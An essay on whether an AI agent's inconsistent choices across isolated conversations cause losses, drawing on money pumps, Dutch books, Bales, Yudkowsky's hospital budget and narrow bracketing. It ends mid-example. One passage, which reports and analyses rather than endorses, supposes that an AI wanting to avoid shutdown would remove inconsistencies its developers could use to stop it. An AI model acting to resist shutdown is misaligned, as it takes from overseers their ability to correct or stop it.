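# Whether inconsistency across contexts costs an AI agent anything when no adversary can link its choices

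## What are incoherent choices, and what could link them?

In decision theory, an agent's choices are coherent if one stable set of preferences could have produced all of them, and incoherent if no such set exists. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have argued that someone who offers an incoherent agent the right trades in the right order can make it pay to end up where it began. Writers on artificial intelligence built on this reasoning to argue that agents must act as if maximising expected utility or else accept avoidable losses, which is known as a coherence argument. Some of these writers also predicted that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning they will steer towards the same kinds of outcome across a wide range of situations.

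The agent in the textbook cases receives one offer after another and carries its gains and losses forward. An AI system that runs on a language model often works differently. The same model may hold many conversations at once, with no access in one to what happens in the others, and may make incompatible choices in them. Whether this inconsistency causes any loss depends on what, if anything, links the conversations.

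### Preference, completeness, transitivity, expected utility

An agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable, or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold over a finite list, we can rank all the options from worst to best, with possible ties, and give each a number, its utility, that marks its place in the ranking.

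Ranking outcomes is not enough to choose between uncertain options. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) derives expected-utility maximisation from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Roughly, independence means that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third should not reverse the preference between them, and continuity means that a small enough change in the probabilities should not reverse a preference.

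Two choices can be enough to break these rules. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a version of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose one person has both preferences, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0. The first preference requires that u($1m) be greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires that 0.45 × u($5m) be greater than 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) greater than u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality. An observer who saw only one of the choices would have no reason to object to it. If the person makes the two choices in different contexts, this is cross-context incoherence, meaning that no single set of stable preferences would produce both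 choices.

### A money pump in three trades

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with, minus a payment. Gustafsson's example is an academic in 1955 with a choice of three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers C to A because C pays much more. He prefers B to C because B brings more prestige for only a little less money, and A to B for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle. Suppose he has 10 units of money and likes each new contract enough to pay the 1 unit that each swap costs.

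| Step | Swap | Contract held | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | 10 |
| First offer | A for C | C | 9 |
| Second offer | C for B | B | 8 |
| Third offer | B for A | A | 7 |

He ends with A minus 3. Refusing every offer would have left him with A and all 10 units, so he has chosen a dominated combination, meaning a set of choices for which another available set gives a better result whatever happens. In Gustafsson's version, a corrupt dean charges $20 a swap, collects $60, and is about to start again. The loss need not be money, as long as the agent ends up certainly worse off in some respect. An example on Arbital is time, which the agent can waste without anyone else gaining it.

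The academic loses because he treats each offer as though it were his only choice, which decision theorists call myopic choice. If he knows that all three offers are coming, and that a refusal ends them, he can reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means finishing with A and 7 units. He prefers C and 9 units, so he stops after the first swap, having paid once for something he wanted. Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that an agent with foresight still loses. The agent holds A and can pay immediately to keep it for good. If he declines, he can take B, and if he declines again, he can take C or keep A. He would take C at the last step, so he would take B at the step before. Since he prefers A to B and foresees ending up with B, he pays at the outset for the contract he already had.

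Gaps in an agent's preferences can also leave it worse off. Someone may have no preference between an apple and an orange without finding them exactly equal. Gustafsson's test is to make one option slightly worse. An indifferent agent will then prefer the other, but an agent that cannot compare the two may still have no preference. Such an agent might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple. But it could as easily keep the orange, so these gaps are not a reliable way to exploit it.

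Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to somebody who knows more is no sign of irrationality. He does not assume that such situations are likely to arise. His argument targets the structure of the preferences and leaves open whether they do any harm in practice. Answering that question also requires knowing which offers arrive and what carries over from one to the next. The foresight requirement is directly relevant to language models, because a model that cannot see its other conversations chooses myopically across them, however well it plans within each.

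### What a context is for a language model

A context is one bounded occasion of choice, such as a single conversation or task run, with its own inputs. For a language model, the boundary is literal. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program stores the conversation and sends all of it with every request. The developer can include earlier "replies" that Claude never gave. In one exception, still in beta testing, the service itself stores the conversation, which expires five minutes after its last request.

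Ten parallel conversations with one model are ten separate texts that pass through the same trained network, and by default none contains anything from the other nine. Contexts are isolated when neither information nor holdings pass between them. The stateless interface stops information from passing, at least on the model's side. Holdings can still be shared, because two instances with access to the same bank account or folder of files share its contents even if neither has any record of the other.

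### Three things that go by the name of incoherence

The same model can choose differently in two contexts for several reasons, and they do not all carry the same risk of loss.

**Random variation between runs.** A language model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random. Outputs can vary even when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable piece. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such differences can change which option the model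 picks when two are almost equally probable.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "incoherence" for this random element. It splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to miss in the same way each time, and variance, the scatter between runs. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where none is. This share can rise while total error falls. If total error drops from 10 to 5 and variance only from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The measure also requires a correct answer, which most preferences don't have. A model that always chose C over A in customer chats and A over C in coding runs would show no scatter in either setting, yet no single ranking would fit both.

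Scatter in a model's choices may not be a fault. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two innocent causes. One is ambiguity, where different runs settle on different reasonable readings of a question. The other is indifference, where a model with no preference must name an option and may follow any weak cue. The paper cites forced choices about saving the lives of people from different countries, in which models picked each country with some probability. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. Whether scatter costs an agent anything depends on whether the agent will pay to swap. An indifferent agent swaps A for C and back for free, so it loses nothing. An agent that pays 1 unit for the swap half the time it is offered, and 1 unit to swap back half the time, loses an average of 2 units for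 every four offers, since the other side loses nothing when the agent refuses.

**Systematic dependence on context** means that the same feature of the input produces the same choice each time. Graham and colleagues cite findings that the values a model expresses vary with the task and that its answers shift with meaningless changes in formatting. This is easier to exploit than random variation, because an exploiter can arrange the input and predict the choice.

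Cross-context incoherence is also the hardest of the three to define, because a difference in context may be a good reason to choose differently. Deleting a file that has a backup, for example, is a different act from deleting the only copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome holds that if the context changes how the agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the change. Without a limit on this, any behaviour counts as coherent, because "C when the prompt ends in a full stop" and "C when it does not" can be described as different outcomes. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. People will disagree about how to apply this limit in particular cases, but a missing backup is surely a good reason to choose differently and a stray full stop is not. Here,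 cross-context incoherence covers only shifts that no good reason explains.

An AI agent's choices may be inconsistent because it receives different instructions from different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic uses the word more broadly in its constitution for Claude, to cover itself, the operators who build on its interface, and end users. Suppose one retailer tells a purchasing agent to buy the cheapest parts and another tells it to buy whatever arrives soonest. If supplier A is cheapest and supplier B is fastest, the agent will choose A for the first retailer and B for the second from identical lists. The two choices fit no single ranking, but each fits the ranking of the company paying for it, just as a broker may make opposite trades for two clients. If both instructions come from departments of one company, however, the conflicting policies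 affect a single set of accounts.

### How contexts become linked

Linking covers anything that joins contexts, and it takes three forms.

Chaining makes the result of one choice the starting point of the next offer. The dean chains his offers when he takes back contract C in exchange for B. He is an adversary, a party who deliberately arranges offers or requests to profit from an agent's inconsistency. Chaining requires that what the agent holds in one context carries over to the next. To profit reliably, an adversary must also know or guess which swap the agent will accept.

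Information can pass between contexts even where holdings do not. A user who gets a refusal in one conversation can reword the request in another, and an agent may read stored notes of what it decided last week. An outsider could use such a record to choose which offer to make, but the agent could also use it to notice that it is about to contradict itself.

Contexts are linked when their outcomes add up, even if there is no contact between them. For example, three instances of one model might have the academic's circular preferences and work for the same owner, with one holding A, one B and one C. Each meets a different seller, who knows nothing of the other two sales. The instances swap A for C, C for B and B for A, each paying 1 unit. No instance goes round in a circle, and each finishes with something it prefers to what it had. The owner still has one A, one B and one C, but has lost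 3 units. The contexts are isolated in the strict sense, since neither information nor holdings pass between them, but they are linked through the owner's total.

### By whose standard is it a cost?

In that example, whether there is a loss depends on whose preferences we judge it by. In the usual money pump, the agent ends up worse off by its own preferences. That standard presupposes an agent with preferences of its own, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly limits coherence arguments to entities whose choices can thwart their preferences. Whether a language model is such an entity is disputable. Even if it is, none of the three instances is worse off by its own preferences. If the loss falls on the model as a whole, its circular preferences provide no fixed scale for measuring it. They establish little more than that each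 of A, B and C is better with the 3 units than without them. Dominated combinations are therefore a useful test, because they show a loss without requiring anyone to decide how good each item is.

The agent's owner, as its principal, can see the loss in an account. If the agent has more than one principal, the same choice may be a loss for one and a gain for another. For example, if a customer asks a shop's AI assistant the same question five times and on the fifth gets a refund that the shop's policy rules out, the shop loses what the customer gains.

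A developer counts still other things as losses, such as customers who leave because they cannot predict the product, and behaviour that passes a safety test in one setting but fails in another. It can also retrain the model. AI Impacts notes that outside parties with this kind of power, such as an AI's creators, mainly want the system's preferences to match their own, and that it is less clear whether they have any further reason to want coherence. A developer might therefore tolerate a lot of inconsistency that doesn't affect anything it cares about, and spend heavily to remove an inconsistency that leaves the model no worse off by the model's own standards.

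### The two positions

One view is that inconsistency across contexts harms an agent only if someone can link those contexts and combine its choices into a sure loss. If the contexts stay isolated, an agent that chooses C over A in one and A over C in another loses nothing.

The opposing view is that users, other agents and stored memory do link the contexts in which deployed AI systems act. It also holds that some losses occur without an adversary, because the results of separate choices add up for whoever bears them.

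## Why might inconsistency be harmless when contexts are isolated?

The claim that isolation makes inconsistency harmless is easiest to assess as an argument with three premises:

1. Incoherent choices harm an agent only by taking it through a series of choices to a sure loss.
2. The series ends in a loss only if someone carries the result of each choice into the next offer.
3. When contexts are isolated, nobody can carry a result from one into another.

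If all three are true, incoherence across isolated contexts does no harm.

Suppose the model instances that swapped contracts A, B and C had worked for three unrelated owners. Each owner would have paid 1 unit for a different contract and would never have bought back the old one. An auditor who looked at any one of the three accounts would find a single ordinary purchase.

But a single owner loses 3 units from the same swaps, even though nobody carried anything between them. This loss counts against premise 2, and how much it matters depends on how often separate choices add up this way. Premise 3 is true by the definition of isolation, so we need evidence on whether deployed AI systems work in isolated contexts at all. Premise 1 is partly a philosophical claim, since it depends on what counts as harm.

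### Who would do the exploiting?

Even when contexts are linked, a money pump works only if someone runs it. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that this is one reason to doubt that advanced AI will become immune to exploitation. He thinks full immunity is less useful than it seems and has drawbacks. He was answering the argument that developers will remove exploitability as they work hard to make AI competent, because exploitable systems are less competent.

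An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation if no exploiter ever appears. To exploit an agent, someone must know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do it. If an AI system had circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral could profit from them. The dean in the contracts example meets all three conditions, but few people who deal with an AI system do.

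Isolation makes inconsistent preferences harder to discover, because an exploiter has to compare at least two contexts to find a reversal. This is less of an obstacle when the model is sold to the public, since anyone can open several conversations, offer swaps and note which ones the model accepts. Bales mentions that an adversary with access to an AI system's source code might find some forms of exploitation easier.

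Bales also argues that consistent preferences give little protection against common forms of exploitation. Exploitative employers rely on economic power and sometimes on threats, fraudsters give people false information, and skilled investors profit from those who understand the market less well. None of these methods requires the victim to have circular preferences, so an exploiter can still use them against an agent whose preferences are consistent. Bales concludes that the benefit of consistency is small but not zero, since some exploiters might have no other method. That seems right for a purchasing agent that believes whatever a supplier tells it, whose owner should worry about lies before circular preferences. But the argument weakens as developers block the easier methods, because a system that is hard to deceive might still accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

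In an online discussion of coherence arguments, a reader raised the same problem by asking who or what would money-pump a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Most known money pumps seemed contrived to this reader, and unlikely to arise without an adversary. Inconsistency might hurt an AI in financial markets or in negotiations with humans, but an AI that learned to avoid exploitation in a market would not necessarily apply the lesson to all its other preferences.

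One person replied in agreement and cited logical induction, a theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, which defines good reasoning in terms of a market of traders with limited computing power. They took this to mean that an agent is under pressure to hold the right beliefs only if others would take its money for holding the wrong ones. Another participant objected that the standard prediction is only that an AI will be coherent enough that people could not rely on its incoherence to shut it down, not that it will be perfectly coherent. Participants also discussed the possibility of several advanced AI systems competing with one another.

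Rival AI systems could plausibly exploit an AI's inconsistencies, since they could have both the motive and the skill. The shutdown example suggests that the AI's own developers could too. They are the people most likely to want to shut it down, and they meet all of Bales's conditions: they can test its preferences in as many conversations as they like, they have a reason to use what they find, and they decide which options it gets. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would therefore have a reason to remove even inconsistencies that no ordinary customer could exploit.

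### What consistency costs

Developers could put the effort of making an AI system consistent into improving something else, such as its knowledge of finance, to use Bales's example. A system that understands the stock market less well than the people it trades with will lose money to them even if its preferences are consistent, so its developers may do better to teach it about markets. Bales accepts that this trade-off would disappear if developers had the resources to improve everything at once, but he doubts that they will.

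Consistency also takes computing power. A full expected-utility calculation has to cover every possible state of the world, and the number of states grows very fast as facts are added. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. Bales cites arguments that the full calculation would need an unrealistic amount of computing. An agent that merely acts as if it had done the calculation still needs some way to reach the same answers. Bales does not think this settles the matter, since an agent can describe the world more coarsely or use an approximation. But a coarse description leaves out detail, and a closer approximation takes more computing.

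An agent that notices more differences between its options has more preferences that could conflict. This may help explain why humans break the axioms of expected utility in various ways while many other animals come close to satisfying them. Bales cites this difference between humans and other animals as a reason to question whether greater intelligence brings greater consistency, but does not claim that it proves the opposite.

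Breaking a cycle also means giving up one of the preferences in it, which can be a loss by the agent's own standards. Suppose the academic with circular preferences could design a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor would pay to swap C for A. The academic prefers C to A, so he would see this as paying for a worse contract. Bales makes this argument about an AI system that trains the next one. The argument works only if the first system cares about outcomes regardless of which agent they belong to.

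The cost of making a model consistent across many separate conversations depends on the method. A shared record of past choices would have to be available in every conversation, which would end their isolation. The alternative is to train the model to choose alike in different contexts. The developer pays for that training once, but the model may then hold millions of conversations. If the contexts turn out to be linked, even a tiny average loss per conversation could add up to more than the cost of the training. Bales's comparison could therefore give a different result for a widely used model than for a single agent.

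### Company boards and democracies

Bales also points to successful institutions whose decisions can be circular. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and three directors can produce a circular result even when each has a consistent ranking. The rankings below fit his example.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
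| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences. Alice and Bob can outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol can choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol can choose Z over X. Something similar can happen in a democracy when successive governments prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies and states keep these procedures despite facing serious competition. Bales infers that exploitability does them little harm, or that the procedures have benefits that outweigh the harm, but he presents this evidence as only suggestive.

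The table shows that a cycle is possible, but not how often one occurs. If a board's members mostly agree, it may never have a cycle for anyone to exploit, and in that case its success isn't evidence about whether cycles are harmless.

When a cycle does exist, an insider may be able to exploit it. Suppose the chair sets the order of votes, and the directors always vote for whichever of two options they prefer. To get Z, the chair puts X against Y, and the winner, X, then loses to Z. Starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with Z against X leads to Y. The chair can get any of the three results, even if the company never pays for a circular series of swaps.

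Boards also have defences that isolated model instances lack. Suppose an outsider sells the board X in place of Y, then Z in place of X, and then offers Y in place of Z. At the third meeting, the directors can see from the minutes that they owned Y at the first. An instance with no access to the other conversations cannot check this. Exploiting a board is also slower. If the board meets once a month, the full circle of trades takes about three months, whereas a program could make the same offers in three conversations in seconds.

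So the examples are some evidence against the idea that competition eliminates every exploitable decision procedure. They are much weaker evidence about a model whose conversations share an account but no memory. Majority voting also has the obvious benefit of letting people who disagree reach a decision they can all accept. A model that serves many principals gets a comparable benefit from following each one's instructions, but nobody benefits when its choices depend on a stray full stop.

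### Refusing the bets

Long before language models existed, philosophers had a similar dispute about beliefs, concerning the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. For this person, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Buying both costs $1.20 and pays back $1 whatever the weather.

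The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem behind the example. If a person's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Conversely, with some restrictions on the bets, odds that obey those laws allow no such set. Many writers have concluded that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

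An old objection is that nobody has to bet. The person may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may see the trap and refuse, and so lose nothing. They could even make money by selling both tickets at those prices, taking in $1.20 and paying out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. The loss is much harder to avoid if the person must state odds and accept bets, and if the opponent is competent and wants the largest possible profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that stating coherent odds is prudent in that situation.

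AI systems differ in how free they are to refuse a bet. An assistant that can decline an offer resembles the bettor who walks away, while one that must quote a price to every customer is much closer to the bettor who has no choice. But refusing also requires knowing that the bets belong together. At 60% confidence, each $0.60 ticket looks fair, and the loss appears only when the tickets are added up. If two instances share an account but not memory, and each sees one ticket, neither has a reason to refuse, so they lose the protection that the objection relies on.

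### A fault is different from a cost

Frank Ramsey introduced the Dutch book in 1926, in a passing remark. He objected that if a person's beliefs were incoherent, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". He called this absurd before adding that a cunning bettor could take advantage of it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms concluded that Ramsey meant the betting loss to illustrate a fault that was already there. On this reading, incoherent beliefs are a fault even if no one bets.

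Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops the idea by treating the betting story as a dramatization. The bookmaker sells someone an option at a high price and buys the same option back, under another description, at a lower one. This works only on a person who values one thing in two ways at the same time, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. He considers it a flaw of rationality in itself. The flaw may be minor, though, and the rewards of inconsistency may sometimes outweigh it.

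David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the argument doesn't need a bookmaker, but thinks Skyrms is wrong to locate the fault in the agent's preferences. He imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no preferences that could be inconsistent. Christensen therefore ties beliefs to bets more loosely. Being two-thirds confident in something makes a bet on it at 2 to 1 fair, other things being equal, even for a person who would never take it. If someone's beliefs make a set of bets look fair, and we can work out in advance that the set must lose, those beliefs are defective.

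One weakness of this argument is that bets that are fair individually may not be fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk all $4. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents" who care only about money and value every dollar equally. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that the fault might then lie in the combination of these agents' beliefs and preferences, not in the beliefs alone. In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*, Maher (1997) examined several attempts to remove practical concerns from the argument and rejected Howson and Urbach's attempt to explain fair bets without relying on preferences.

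Armendt's version has exceptions too. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain that it is true. This uncertainty violates some formulations of the laws of probability, but the person hasn't valued the same thing in two different ways. The encyclopedia entry concludes that a Dutch book does show a defect in how an agent evaluates its options, if we assume the right connection between beliefs and the evaluation of bets.

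The reasoning applies less clearly across contexts, because the flaw Armendt describes belongs to one mind at one time. *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991) examines arguments that extend Dutch books to bets made at different times. According to Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, Christensen showed that such bets have the same structure as bets with two people who disagree. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, so Christensen concluded that losing to bets spread over time need not be a sign of irrationality.

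Suppose one instance of a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and another puts it at 40%. A bookmaker sells the first instance a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.70, and buys an identical ticket from the second for $0.40.

| Weather | First instance | Second instance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.30 | −$0.60 | −$0.30 |
| Dry | −$0.70 | +$0.40 | −$0.30 |

Neither owner faces a sure loss if the instances act for different owners, but if the instances share an account, it loses $0.30 whatever the weather. Miller makes the same point about a married couple who disagree about the weather and share a bank account.

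Miller sees no principled reason to condemn inconsistency in a single person but excuse it in the other two cases. He compares all three to what computer scientists call a Byzantine failure, in which a faulty component gives different values to different parts of a system and nothing catches the error. Isolated conversations fit this description quite well, since by default no process checks their answers against each other.

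Whether the two instances have a divided mind or merely disagree depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the trained network, which has both tendencies at once, the case looks like Armendt's. If each conversation is a separate agent, it looks more like Christensen's pair. But Christensen allows people to disagree because they may reasonably start from different assumptions. Two instances of one model come from the same training, so if they also have the same evidence, that reason doesn't justify their disagreement.

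Even if incoherence is a fault in an agent's attitudes, it may not leave anyone worse off. Someone could hold contradictory opinions about a distant star for a lifetime and never suffer for it. Armendt and Christensen could therefore both be right that incoherence is a fault, and it could still be harmless when contexts are isolated. Their arguments rule out only the further inference that nothing is wrong with incoherence if it does no harm.

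Inconsistency in beliefs is more likely to cause harm than inconsistency in preferences, because beliefs can be wrong about the world. If two instances give rain a 70% and a 40% chance on the same evidence, at least one has probably misjudged the chance, and a user who relies on that forecast may leave the umbrella at home. If one instance prefers a professorship with more prestige and another prefers one with more pay, no fact about the world makes either preference mistaken in the same way.

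## Can inconsistent choices waste resources when nobody exploits them?

Suppose an AI assistant books two trips for the same traveller in separate conversations. In one, it pays $50 extra for a train that arrives an hour sooner. In the other, it declines to pay $10 extra for a flight that would also save an hour. Neither conversation has any record of the other, and the railway and the airline charge their usual prices. If the assistant had made the opposite choice each time, the traveller would have saved the same hour for $40 less.

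Nobody arranged these offers to profit from the assistant, and nobody carried the result of one choice into the next. The case therefore counts against the premise that incoherent choices lead to a loss only when somebody does these things. The two conversations are linked because the same traveller pays both bills.

### A loss whatever an hour is worth

We can call this a loss without knowing how much the traveller values an hour. The table compares the assistant's choices with the best ones available, for travellers who value an hour at $5, $30 and $80. The gain is the value of the time saved minus the extra fare.

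| Value of an hour | Best choices | Gain from best choices | Gain from the assistant's choices | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Refuse both | $0 | −$45 | $45 |
| $30 | Take only the flight | $20 | −$20 | $40 |
| $80 | Take both | $100 | $30 | $70 |

The shortfall is $40 for any value of an hour between $10 and $50, and larger outside that range. No single value makes both choices right, although either could be right by itself. A traveller whose hour is worth $80 should take the train, and one whose hour is worth $5 should refuse the flight.

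This assumes that the two hours are worth the same to the traveller, which they may not be if the train is for a job interview and the flight is for a holiday.

A fixed price for time would have prevented the waste without any communication between the conversations. If the traveller's standing instructions had set a limit of $20 per hour saved, the assistant would have refused the train and taken the flight. With a limit of $60, it would have taken both. That might cost more than this traveller wants to spend, but no other pair of choices would have saved as much time for less money.

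### Three trades with three strangers

A money pump can also drain an account without anyone running it. The owner of the three instances that swapped contracts A, B and C lost money this way. The table lists their trades, each with a seller unconnected to the other two.

| Instance | Item at the start | Item at the end | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | −1 |
| Second | C | B | −1 |
| Third | B | A | −1 |
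| Owner's total | A, B and C | A, B and C | −3 |

No seller needed to know the instances' preferences or meet any instance twice. The trades could even happen at the same time. An agent with foresight can stop an ordinary money pump after one swap, but foresight would not help these instances because each gets only one offer.

Here the sellers end up 3 units richer, so the money has only changed hands. In other cases, the agent loses something that nobody else gains. Arbital gives an example from AI researcher Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will spend a lot of time in taxis, and nobody gains that time, although the drivers earn the fares.

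Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if a series of trades could lead it to a guaranteed loss. By this definition, an agent can be exploitable even if nobody wants to exploit it, and the damaging trades could come along by accident. Bales questions whether exploiters will appear, but an exploitable agent's losses also depend on how often ordinary sellers happen to offer those trades.

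### The hospital budget

The travel and trading examples follow the pattern of an argument on Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In it, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend. Robert comes from a 2000 psychology experiment, in which most subjects were angry with him for even considering whether a child's transplant was worth the money. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert cares only about the total number of lives saved. Three of Robert's options are listed below, with the cost per life.

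| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Liver transplant for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose one committee approves the transplant while another, drawing on the same budget, turns down ten dialysis machines that would each save three lives. The hospital could save 30 people instead of one by moving the $1 million from the transplant to the machines, even though each committee may have a persuasive case for its decision.

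The same comparison works for the whole list, using the highest price per life that the hospital paid and the lowest price that it refused. If the price it paid is higher than the price it refused, it could save more lives by moving money from the expensive option to the cheaper one. If the price it paid is lower, any figure between the two fits every decision. If Robert accepts everything under $500,000 per life and rejects everything over $600,000, he acts like someone who values a life at $550,000. He may never have thought of such a figure, and might be horrified by it. Yudkowsky claims only that an administrator who wastes no lives must act as if he had one.

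No opponent appears anywhere in this argument. The decisions are linked by the budget and by Robert's concern for the total.

Yudkowsky supplies most of the qualifications that this rule needs. Robert may have to refuse a $200 million programme that would save 100,000 people at $2,000 each because he can't afford it. He might also spend his last $4 million on saving 8 people because he can't afford a $5 million option that would save 15. Neither choice is wasteful, though both would look wasteful to an auditor who considered only the prices. Yudkowsky also describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist, not as proofs.

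A more serious difficulty is that Robert might not count lives equally. If he values one child as much as five grandparents, a smaller total could be exactly what he wants. Yudkowsky answers with an example about fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She is worse off however many apples an orange is worth to her, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer. Similarly, if Robert trades old lives for young ones at different rates in two decisions, he could rearrange his spending to save more people of one age without losing anyone of the other.

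Real spending on safety varies even more than in Robert's list. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical measures and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. If money could move freely between two measures at these medians, the amount that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

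Whether the difference is waste is disputed. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling objects that Tengs's work with her co-author John Graham rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. She also accuses Graham of encouraging people to misread the data as showing that federal regulations kill 60,000 Americans a year. Robert's case avoids this dispute because Yudkowsky stipulates what Robert cares about and gives him control of all the money. But a factory that pays for filters and a hospital that pays for surgery have separate budgets, and the people they protect may not agree that their years of life should be added together.

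### Consistent preferences can lose money too

In the examples so far, the agents applied different standards in different contexts. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, show that an agent with the same preferences everywhere may also waste resources. They study narrow bracketing, which means making each choice separately, without regard to the combined outcome. Their main example adapts one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A participant makes both of the decisions below, and both count towards the final payment.

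| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | A: gain £2.40 | B: 25% chance of gaining £10, otherwise nothing |
| (ii) | C: lose £7.50 | D: 75% chance of losing £10, otherwise nothing |

Many people like the certain gain in A, and many choose D because it gives them a chance of avoiding the loss. This fits prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, in which they avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. But the combined results look like this:

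| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A with D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B with C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

Choosing B and C pays £0.10 more than choosing A and D, at the same odds. B pays £2.50 on average, so someone who chooses A gives up an average of £0.10 to avoid the risk. D is the same lottery as B with £10 taken off each result, so someone who then chooses D takes on the same risk again. They get nothing for it, because D's average is no better than the certain loss in C.

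Choosing B with C gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum as choosing A with D, and a better chance of reaching some sums. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Someone who chooses A with D might still end up with more money, because the lotteries in B and D depend on separate draws, but nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose that pair.

The problem doesn't depend on treating gains and losses differently. Rabin and Weizsäcker generalise it using the risk premium, which is how much average payoff a person would give up for certainty. For example, someone who finds a sure $45 as good as an even chance of $0 or $100 has a risk premium of $5, because the lottery pays $50 on average. They show in Proposition 1 that if adding the same sum to every payoff in a lottery changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than some amount, then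 in some pair of independent choices that person picks a combination that is worse by that amount.

To see how the proof works, suppose the same person worries less about risk when the sums are larger, and finds a sure $1,049 exactly as good as an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. The risk premium for this lottery is only $1. Now offer two choices:

- $46 for certain, or an even chance of $0 or $100. The person takes the $46, since the lottery is worth only $45 to them.
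- $1,048 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. The person takes the lottery, since it is worth $1,049 to them.

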